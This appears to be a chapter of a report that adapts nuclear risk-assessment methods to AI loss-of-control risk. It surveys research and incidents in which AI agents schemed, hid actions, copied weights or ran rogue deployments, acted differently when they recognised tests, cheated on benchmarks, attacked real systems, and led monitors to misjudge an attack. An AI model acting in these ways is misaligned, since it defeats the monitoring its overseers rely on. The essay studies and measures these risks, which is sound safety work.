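Incident timelines show what the missing data would look like. An assessor might record the attack on Hugging Face as two days of unauthorised activity, from the new message board to the exposed credentials, followed by three days of established presence that ended in removal. One escalation in two days gives an estimated rate of 0.5 a day, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 2.8. No escalation during the three-day stage means only that the rate there is probably below one a day.

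Even a hundred such records would estimate a rate only to within about 20%, and only if the agents and safeguards stayed the same while the records accumulated. Public records are also biased, because people tend to hear about the incidents that escalated. A developer could reduce this bias by logging the start and end times of every minor breach, including breaches that staff stopped within minutes.

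## Intermediate outcomes used in place of catastrophe

A model of escalation that ends in "irreversible loss" has an endpoint that nobody has ever recorded. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with deaths from reactor accidents, so they used earlier events, called surrogates, that are easier to define and estimate.

### Why nuclear analysts count damaged cores

The NRC's 1986 safety goals limit risks to people's health. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and running a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a method for licensing advanced reactors translates these limits into annual risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

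Testing a plant against those limits directly requires modeling where the wind carries the radioactive material and how quickly people leave. The NRC's advisory committee thought this impractical for routine decisions about individual plants, so the NRC uses two surrogates that it describes as easier to compute. Core damage frequency stands in for the cancer limit and measures how often accidents would overheat enough of the core to harm people off site if its contents escaped. Large early release frequency stands in for the sudden-death limit and measures how often the containment building would rapidly release radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby.

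The benchmarks are 0.0001 a year for core damage and 0.00001 for a large early release. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how regulators apply them when an operator wants to change a plant. Regulators will consider a change that adds less than 0.000001 a year to core damage frequency even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the increase is between 0.000001 and 0.00001, the operator has to show that the total is below 0.0001. Regulators would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and the NRC treats all these boundaries as approximate.

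Core damage works as a surrogate because almost any reactor accident that could kill people outside the plant has to damage the fuel first. Analysts can estimate its frequency from the plant's equipment and staff, without knowing who lives nearby. They can also learn from near misses, such as when a plant loses its outside power supply and NRC staff calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. The NRC also calculated the link to deaths, using existing PRAs to find how often large early releases could occur without exceeding its sudden-death limit.

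The 1986 policy proposed an earlier surrogate, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff tried to base a definition on releases that could kill at least one person at a typical site. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the goal several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits it was supposed to represent, and the NRC gave up. Two years later, an industry research institute defined a large early release by the size and timing of the leak. One version was an opening that occurs no later than four hours after the reactor vessel breaks and is big enough to empty the containment building within an hour. The NRC then adopted a large early release measure with its own definition.

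Even the successful surrogates have limits. During some shutdown work the containment building is open and core damage could lead straight to a release, so the NRC suggests a core damage limit ten times stricter. For some advanced reactors, designers don't use these surrogates and instead compare the frequency of each kind of accident with the radiation dose at the site boundary. Neither surrogate measures land contamination, although NRC staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that it could be a major harm to society.

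### Four candidates for AI

A surrogate outcome for AI catastrophe would need a definition that different assessors apply in the same way, and a method for observing the event and estimating its frequency.

| Candidate | Definition | Observation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment | Needs a minimum size and duration | Hard, because people don't know about it | From its steps, or from planted test cases |
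| Model copies its weights out | Clear: a copy exists on a computer outside the developer's control | Easier, because the files are large | Mainly from its steps |
| Sustained unauthorised use of computing power | Needs a threshold, such as 1,000 processor-hours in a week | Developers can compare actual use with approved jobs | Partly from records of smaller cases |
| Agent keeps acting after a stop order | Clear once there is a time limit | Easy if the developer logs orders and actions | From repeated drills |

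Rogue deployment is the broadest of these. METR's definition depends on whether people know about the agents and have permitted them. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines it as a model running without the developer's safety measures. A stolen model run by a thief would meet Redwood's definition but probably not METR's, because the thief knows about it and approves. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because OpenAI launched the agents itself and deliberately switched off some safeguards. Assessors could disagree about whether it was a rogue deployment under either definition.

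Rogue deployments also vary in size, so a count that ignores size would be a poor measure of danger. Redwood Research describes deployments that range from a few processors for an hour to most of a data centre, and METR found only small ones plausible in early 2026.

A developer could estimate how many rogue deployments it misses by planting some. Suppose a security team secretly starts 20 unauthorised runs and the monitoring staff find eight of them. If the staff also find two real ones, the developer can estimate that there were five real ones in total. That estimate is probably too low, because an agent that is trying to hide may be harder to find than a planted run.

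Copied weights are the closest match to core damage, because an assessor can establish where a file is without determining what the model intended. Redwood Research thinks developers could detect such copying by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. It considers unauthorised use inside the company harder to prevent but easier to stop, because the developer can shut down its own machines. The measure doesn't apply to a developer that publishes its weights, just as core damage isn't a suitable measure for every reactor design.

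Disobeying a stop order is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is less informative. An agent may disobey only because it is finishing a command when the order arrives, and an agent that nobody has noticed never receives an order. Unauthorised computing is more informative but harder to measure, because an agent could hide its work inside an approved job and nothing unusual would appear in the developer's accounts.

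For any of the four, a developer could copy the NRC's use of near misses. Suppose that agents gain administrator access 20 times a year and that each time there is a 0.05% chance of a rogue deployment. The expected frequency is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 a year, even if no rogue deployment has ever happened. (The figures are invented.)

### Three degrees of loss of control

In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues divide events by how bad they are:

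- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They rate events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt harm it has already started. They estimate both from economic cost, reasoning that worse and longer disasters cost more.

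A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded: two attacks on infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The other four count as strict, and all of them end in extinction. All 12 exceed the $1.4 billion boundary for deviation, which comes from a US government threshold for national-level events.

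Stix and colleagues infer that researchers writing about loss of control don't mean small, containable failures. The sample offers some support for this, but it leaves out 28 of the 40 scenarios, and people who write about AI disasters naturally choose large ones.

A bigger problem for a risk assessor is that the graph uses the same cost estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence. All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the graph adds nothing to a list of costs. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but consider them close enough for these scenarios. They are not close for the events an assessor might use as surrogates. If a model copied its weights to an unknown server and did nothing else, the event would count as a deviation because its cost so far would be almost zero, even though the copy might never be recovered. An assessor could avoid this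 by rating persistence separately, for example by the hours or days people need to regain control.

### Warning signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators (behaviours that would signal a loss of control) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation) and gradual drift away from aligned behaviour.

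| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
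| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, harm at scale |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to assign a level. It came out of a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but agents hid what they were doing and broke into a real company's systems, which suggests Level 4.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that evidence already exists for all seven indicators, including from real use. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it makes the presence of an indicator alone less useful as a warning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessor sees a 5% chance that a serious loss of control is approaching, and that people would observe deception in 99% of such cases and in 95% of all others. Observing deception would raise the assessor's estimate only from 5% to 5.2%. A sharp rise in how often deception occurs could be much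 more informative if the assessor knows how many tasks the agents performed.

Like the developers' verbal ratings, the levels can't be used in a calculation, but they could help a company decide when to act. For instance, the company could agree in advance to restrict its agents' access whenever it reaches Level 3.

### Routes that bypass the surrogate

Suppose a developer expects 0.01 rogue deployments a year and thinks 5% of them would lead to catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe by this route is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year. The developer may have evidence for the 0.01, but the 5% is a judgement about events nobody has seen. It could also change with each model, much as opening the containment building changes the consequences of core damage. If a more capable model raised the 5% to 20%, the risk would quadruple even if the rate of rogue deployments stayed the same.

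A catastrophe may also happen without any rogue deployment. In Redwood Research's examples, a model running normally, with every safeguard on, sabotages safety research so that its developer trusts an unsafe successor, or puts small errors into intelligence analysis that lead a government into a foolish war. If such routes add 0.001 a year to the risk, the total is 0.0015 a year, and the surrogate captures only a third of it.

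The missing share may be smaller, because Redwood Research expects that, without a rogue deployment, an early powerful model would need a large number of harmful actions to cause a catastrophe, which would give the developer many chances to notice. But it acknowledges that a model might need only a few actions to sabotage its successor's alignment. Of the eight pathways in Anthropic's reports, only self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment could themselves serve as surrogates. A model could follow the other six while still running where its developer put it.

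The gap becomes more dangerous once a developer has a target to meet, because the easiest way to lower the count of rogue deployments may not lower the risk. The table starts with the figures above and shows three ways a developer could report fewer rogue deployments.

| What the developer does | Rogue deployments a year | Chance that each leads to catastrophe | Risk by other routes | Total risk |
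|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Prevents nine in ten of every kind | 0.001 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| Prevents nine in ten of the clumsy ones | 0.0019 | 22% | 0.001 | 0.00142 |
| Prevents nine in ten by moving staff away from checking safety research | 0.001 | 5% | 0.0015 | 0.00155 |

In the second row, the count falls by 90% but the risk falls by only 30%, which is still real progress. The third row assumes that nine in ten of the original deployments were clumsy, each with a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the rest were careful, each with a 41% chance. Better monitoring removes most of the clumsy ones, so the count falls by 81% and the total risk by about 5%. In the last row, the count falls by 90% and the risk rises.

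The NRC faced a version of this problem, because an operator judged only on core damage could protect the core well and neglect the containment building. The NRC's advisory committee therefore supported a second benchmark, that containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Redwood Research's proposal for AI also has two parts. A developer would have to show that, while its safeguards are in place, no rogue deployment will happen and the model can't directly cause a catastrophe.

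The second part needs its own measure. A developer could have people or unrelated models repeat a random sample of its safety experiments, and count how often the conclusion changes. The count would include honest mistakes and miss flaws shared by both sets of researchers. It would still provide some evidence about sabotaged research, which a falling number of rogue deployments cannot provide.

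## How much an alignment intervention lowers the estimate

Monitoring and access limits make a harmful attempt less likely to succeed. Alignment training is meant to make an AI model less likely to try, so in a risk model it mostly lowers propensity. It can also raise opportunity, because people supervise an AI model less once they trust it, as they did with Mythos Preview.

### Recalculating with one factor changed

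In a PRA, analysts judge a safety measure by changing the factor it affects, leaving the rest alone and recalculating the total. Suppose that a developer sees three routes to serious harm in a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Route | Chance that it starts | Chance that the monitor misses it | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deliberately attempts harm | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The model makes a dangerous mistake | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
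| An outsider steals the model | 0.0001 | 1 (the monitor doesn't cover theft) | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.0015. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines risk reduction worth as the present total divided by the total if one part worked perfectly. If the model never attempted harm, the total would be 0.0005, so perfect alignment has a risk reduction worth of 0.0015 / 0.0005 = 3. A perfect monitor would leave only the theft, so its risk reduction worth is 15. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* also allows the difference, which is 0.001 for perfect alignment, instead of the ratio.

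Risk achievement worth is the total risk if one part always failed, divided by the present total. Without a monitor, the risk would be about nine times higher. If the model were certain to attempt harm, it would be about 67 times higher. Vesely and colleagues recommend risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. A perfect monitor would reduce the developer's risk most, but the risk would rise most if the developer were wrong about the model's good behaviour.

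No developer can buy perfection, so the more useful comparison is between realistic changes.

| Change | Total risk | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Training cuts deliberate attempts by 90% | 0.0006 | 60% |
| Better monitoring halves the misses | 0.0008 | 47% |
| Both | 0.00035 | 77% |

Alignment training now ranks first. The two gains don't add up to 107%, because each removes some risk that the other would have removed.

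The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, says it is best to calculate each option's effect on the total, and treats importance measures as a substitute when that is difficult. It warns that gaps in a PRA distort these measures. If the developer's model omitted a fourth route that bypasses the monitor and adds 0.0003, it would put the perfect monitor's risk reduction worth at 15, when the correct value is 4.5. The committee adds that parts unimportant individually may be important as a group. A developer who tested twenty small safeguards one at a time might find each dispensable and wrongly drop them all.

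### Training models not to scheme

The 90% in the table is a placeholder for a value that developers would have to measure. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to measure such a value. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

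OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it can't comply. OpenAI hoped the models would learn the principles rather than how to avoid getting caught. To check this, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments that differed from those used in training.

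| Test | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The chats resemble real ones in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI cautions that the last row uses a different method and isn't directly comparable with the others. The company doesn't fully understand why the fall was smaller, but suspects the models' awareness of being tested played a part.

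The models' awareness of being tested increased after the anti-scheming training, as it also does after ordinary capability training. To see whether this awareness affected covert actions, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar finding from Anthropic about a model that almost never misbehaved in tests but often identified them as tests. The model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness.

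An assessor can calculate how much of the fall could be due to the model recognising tests. If a model misbehaves in a share m of all test runs and recognises a share a of them as tests, its misbehaviour rate in the other runs is at most m / (1 − a). The trained o3 misbehaved in 0.4% of runs, so its rate in the runs it didn't recognise is at most 0.8% if it recognised half the tests and 4% if it recognised nine in ten. That rate could be as high as the original 13% only if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests. The training therefore probably had some real effect, though nobody knows a exactly.

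Comparing a model's behavior before and after an intervention would be more informative in simulated deployments than in traditional alignment tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs that a model was aware of being tested were 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional tests than in real traffic. The rate in simulated deployments was much closer to that in real traffic.

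### From the test to the total

Suppose that the 97% fall is entirely real for the behaviour the test elicits. The total risk still falls by less, because some of it comes from behaviour that the test doesn't elicit:

fall in total risk = share of risk the test covers × fall in the tested behaviour

If the test covers four-fifths of the risk, the total falls by 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%. If it covers half, the total falls by about 49%, and if it covers a fifth, by about 19%.

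The formula also shows when to stop improving a test score. If the tests cover four-fifths of the misbehaviour, another round of training that removed nine-tenths of the remaining tested misbehaviour would lower the total by only two percentage points. A new test that elicited the untested fifth, followed by equally effective training, would lower it by about 19.

Developers don't know how large the missing share is, but they sometimes learn that it exists. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment that Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests and thinks there are probably other gaps.

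The 78% is also an upper limit because training can affect the other factors. If the few attempts that remained after training were five times as likely to get past the monitor, the total would fall by 68% instead. The developer might also respond to the good result by giving the model more access. If that multiplied the remaining risk by about 4.5, it would cancel the whole reduction.

### Ten failures and the tests used to fix them

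Developers may soon be able to produce such results cheaply and in large numbers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents searched for training methods to fix ten problems, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five benchmarks, but never the benchmark questions.

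A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. If a benchmark counts failures, a method that closes 85% of the gap leaves 15% of the untrained model's failures, so an assessor would multiply the estimate for that behaviour by 0.15. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

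On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison favors the agents, because they could try again more than 150 times, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The best automated method also did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same audit.

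For assessing loss of control, the study's biggest limitation is its choice of problems. The agents could fix only what a benchmark can measure, and there is no benchmark for a failure that is very rare or that nobody has seen. The power-seeking tests included text adventure games, which are very different from an agent copying itself out of a company's systems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

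### When the test becomes the target

Training against a measure can make the measure less reliable. This happened when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. The method had fixed something specific to the first benchmark instead of the underlying problem.

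Refusing more requests is another easy way to raise a safety score. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version got 48 points, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 22.

Luck also inflates the winning method's score. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score will typically be about eight points too high. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught among 1,601 methods.

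Evaluating the winner with a test that played no part in choosing it avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues used simulated audits for this in their main experiment. On deception, the winning method scored 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model and 5.4 for a method from the middle of the ranking. Training had helped, but the winner's higher benchmark score had not made it measurably safer than the mid-ranked method.

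Even a fresh test may not show whether an intervention has reduced scheming. OpenAI points out that training could either remove a model's tendency to scheme or teach it to scheme more carefully, and that the two look the same from outside. An assessor who can't tell them apart should give some weight to the second possibility, in which the measured propensity falls but the real one doesn't.

### Safeguards that share a flaw

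Developers therefore combine alignment training with other safeguards, but these may fail together, like generators that share a fuel tank. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven alignment techniques would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly the failures are correlated, but it suggests that, as with monitors, a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances.

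After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitors missed the attack because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led them to classify the attack as causing no real harm. The same biased reasoning therefore undermined both the model's alignment and a safeguard meant to catch alignment failures. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions, did catch the behaviour reliably.

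### Ten reassuring papers

Different pieces of evidence for a safety claim can also share a flaw. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align their successors and help estimate the probability that the next model is scheming. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent sabotages anything.

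One reason is that nobody can measure alignment directly, so someone has to judge how much they can infer about the real model from a proxy, such as an honesty test. People are often bad at this. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. They may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but in alignment a developer might release a misaligned model before that happens.

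The other reason is that pieces of evidence can be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same assumption about how models work. To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper would certainly be reassuring if the model weren't scheming, and would be reassuring half the time if it were.

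| How the assessor treats ten reassuring papers | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| As independent | 0.02% |
| With a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers would be reassuring regardless | 2.5% |
| With a 1% chance of the same thing | 0.3% |

The second figure is about a hundred times the first, even though the papers contain no mistakes apart from the assumption. A hundred more papers that rely on the same assumption would lower the 2.5% only to 2.4%. One study that greatly strengthened the evidence for the assumption could lower the estimate to 0.3%.

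Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how large this effect is in practice, but they expect it to be worse with agents than with human researchers. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents share weights and training data and produce far more papers. The automated mitigation study avoids part of the problem because it ranks methods by benchmark scores rather than reviewers' judgments. An assessor using its results in a risk model still has to judge how well the benchmark scores predict behaviour in real use.

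### Which evidence to buy

Even so, a comparison between models is often more trustworthy than an absolute figure, as it was for misbehaviour rates. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how worrying 30% is, because it is unsure about its test setup. The drop from 80% to 30% is more informative, if the simulation affected all three models alike.

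An intervention that reliably lowers one factor may not reliably lower the total. In the three-route example, training cut deliberate attempts by 90% and the total by 60%. If the model's original chance of attempting harm were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same training would lower the total by only 15%, while halving the monitor's misses would lower it by 42%. Training lowers the total more than halving the misses only if the original chance of attempting harm is above 0.005.

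The developer therefore only needs to know whether the attempt rate is above or below 0.005, and a test that could settle that is worth running. More research on theft wouldn't affect the choice, because neither option changes the risk from that route.

Uncertainty importance, a measure in the NRC's glossary, is how strongly the total responds to an input multiplied by the input's standard deviation. In the example, the total rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in either the attempt rate or the mistake rate. If the standard deviations are 0.01 for attempts and 0.001 for mistakes, the uncertainty about attempts matters ten times as much. A developer with money for one more study should spend it on measuring how often the model attempts harm in realistic conditions, even if its existing tests of mistakes are easier to repeat.

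## Whether gradual loss of human influence can be modeled as an event

A developer could show that its models never attempt harm and still help bring about a future that people no longer control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss of control could spread through a whole society without any AI system breaking out or planning anything. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing AI wherever it does a job better than a person.

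### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that these systems can't run without people. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by one co-author, predicts that institutions will serve people less well once human thinking stops being useful to them.

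In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers spend their wages on what they want, so companies produce it. If AI does the work, less of the money reaches workers and companies have less reason to cater to them. Competition also pushes every company to reduce human oversight, since one that insists on close oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

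Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, calls this a great point.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs human guards, who can refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need taxpayers less and can act more independently of them. AI could reduce a government's need for both taxpayers and guards.

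Kulveit and colleagues argue that protecting people's interests in one sector can weaken their position in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Households could pay their bills, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction.

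### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity's future. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have already damaged trust and the economy when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same attack.

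Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also divide society-wide risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and point out that no single AI system has to behave badly. The two gradual accounts pose different problems for a risk assessor, however. Kasirzadeh's ends with a trigger that can go into an event tree, but in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence without any trigger.

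### Where an event tree breaks down

An event tree needs an initiating event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) provides one in a pathway that runs from widespread use of AI, through the event "AI displaces human labour", to people who can't afford to live. But the paper also describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. The displacement of labour would cover many hiring decisions over many years, so an analyst would have to specify how much labour is displaced, and by when, before giving it a probability.

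After an initiating event, an event tree branches at barriers that hold or fail. During a gradual loss of human influence, elections may go ahead, courts may sit and every AI system may do what its user asked, so there may be no failed barrier to model. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers accidents in which no component fails, but it analyzes controllers with defined jobs, and no person or agency has the job of preserving human influence across the economy, culture and the state.

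Event trees also run in one direction, whereas in this process job losses weaken voters, who are then less able to slow further job losses. Finally, a reactor's water level can be measured, but people would disagree about how to measure human influence and about how much of it they could lose before the loss was a catastrophe.

### Turning a threshold into an event

An assessor could still define a threshold, as reactor engineers did with the water level. The threshold could apply to the share of a government's revenue that depends on human labour, including income taxes and taxes on what workers buy. Suppose the share is now 80%, and the event is a fall below 30%. The assessor gives a 50% chance that the share shrinks by 2% a year, a 30% chance of 5% a year and a 20% chance of 10% a year. (The figures here and in the next two examples are invented.) The share would cross the threshold after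 about 49, 19 or 9 years respectively, so the chance that it does so within 20 years is 50%.

Crossing a threshold is a clear event with a probability, but that probability depends heavily on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 25%, the middle case takes 23 years, and the chance of a crossing within 20 years drops to 20%. The calculation can't determine which threshold matters. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to later work.

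Researchers could get some evidence from rentier states by comparing how governments with different revenue sources treat their citizens. This comparison would probably understate the danger, since those governments still need human officials and soldiers.

A crossing might also be temporary, for example if a recession cut wages for two years. Early data could be misleading. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so an assessor watching tax revenue during the rise would see a reassuring trend.

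### Shocks on a changing background

A second approach keeps the event tree but lets its probabilities change as society changes. Suppose a severe national crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each year. A government could use such a crisis to end elections permanently, which is easier when it doesn't need its citizens' taxes.

| Period | Revenue that depends on labour | Chance that a crisis ends elections for good | Risk per year |
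|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 80% | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Years 11 to 20 | 50% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Years 21 to 30 | 20% | 40% | 0.02 |

The risk over thirty years is about 23%. An assessor who assumed the same frequency of crises but used today's 1% throughout would get 1.5%.

This method suits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis well, because the slow damage appears as a rising chance that a shock is fatal. But it misses cases where a government gradually stops responding to its citizens without any crisis. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which isn't about AI, similarly separates gradual change from shocks. Its thresholds come from continuous change, and adding shocks such as wars or asteroid impacts would require random jumps or parameters that vary over time.

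### Following the whole system

System dynamics drops the event and follows a few quantities, called state variables, as they affect one another. In a very simple version, s is the share of revenue that depends on labour, and citizens' influence over policy is assumed to equal s. The share then changes each year at this rate:

−0.1 × s × (1 − s) + r × s × (0.8 − s)

The first part is automation, which speeds up as citizens lose the influence to slow it. The second is opposition, citizens' efforts to restore the share to 80%. They try harder the further the share has fallen, but succeed less as their influence shrinks. The number r sets how effective their efforts are.

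| Year | Steady fall of 2% a year | Feedback, no opposition (r = 0) | Feedback and opposition (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| 20 | 54% | 35% | 65% |
| 40 | 36% | 7% | 61% |

With r at 0.2, the share settles at 60%. With r at 0.1, opposition only cancels the feedback, and the share keeps falling by 2% a year. After ten years the three columns are still fairly close, so an assessor with noisy data might not be able to tell which of them society was following.

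A more realistic model would be much harder to fit. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) describes a civilisation using five variables, including resilience and legitimacy, that affect one another after delays. In the model, society can cross a threshold before it has adapted. The equations have 39 parameters (17 strengths of influence, 17 delays and five growth rates), and there are very few historical cases from which to estimate them.

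Kasirzadeh recommends system dynamics as a next step and names validation as a major challenge. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict by arguing that tracing the connections shows what to monitor. That is fair, but monitoring doesn't produce a forecast. To get a probability, an assessor would have to run the model with many values of r and count the runs that cross a threshold, and would again have to decide where to set that threshold.

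### Whether people would push back

Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about r. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a public backlash slowed that progress, automation would advance more slowly than the 0.1 in the formula implies.

Historical precedent also favours the sceptics, since aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed rules and institutions to manage their hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but reply that it shows adaptation is possible, not that it will be fast enough.

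Better AI might help people resist a gradual loss of influence. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter disputes the claim that technical success in alignment wouldn't be enough, and points to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction. An honest AI adviser could also warn people that they were losing influence. It would be less useful if its makers had forbidden it to suggest anything that might weaken the government, since weakening the government could be part of the remedy.

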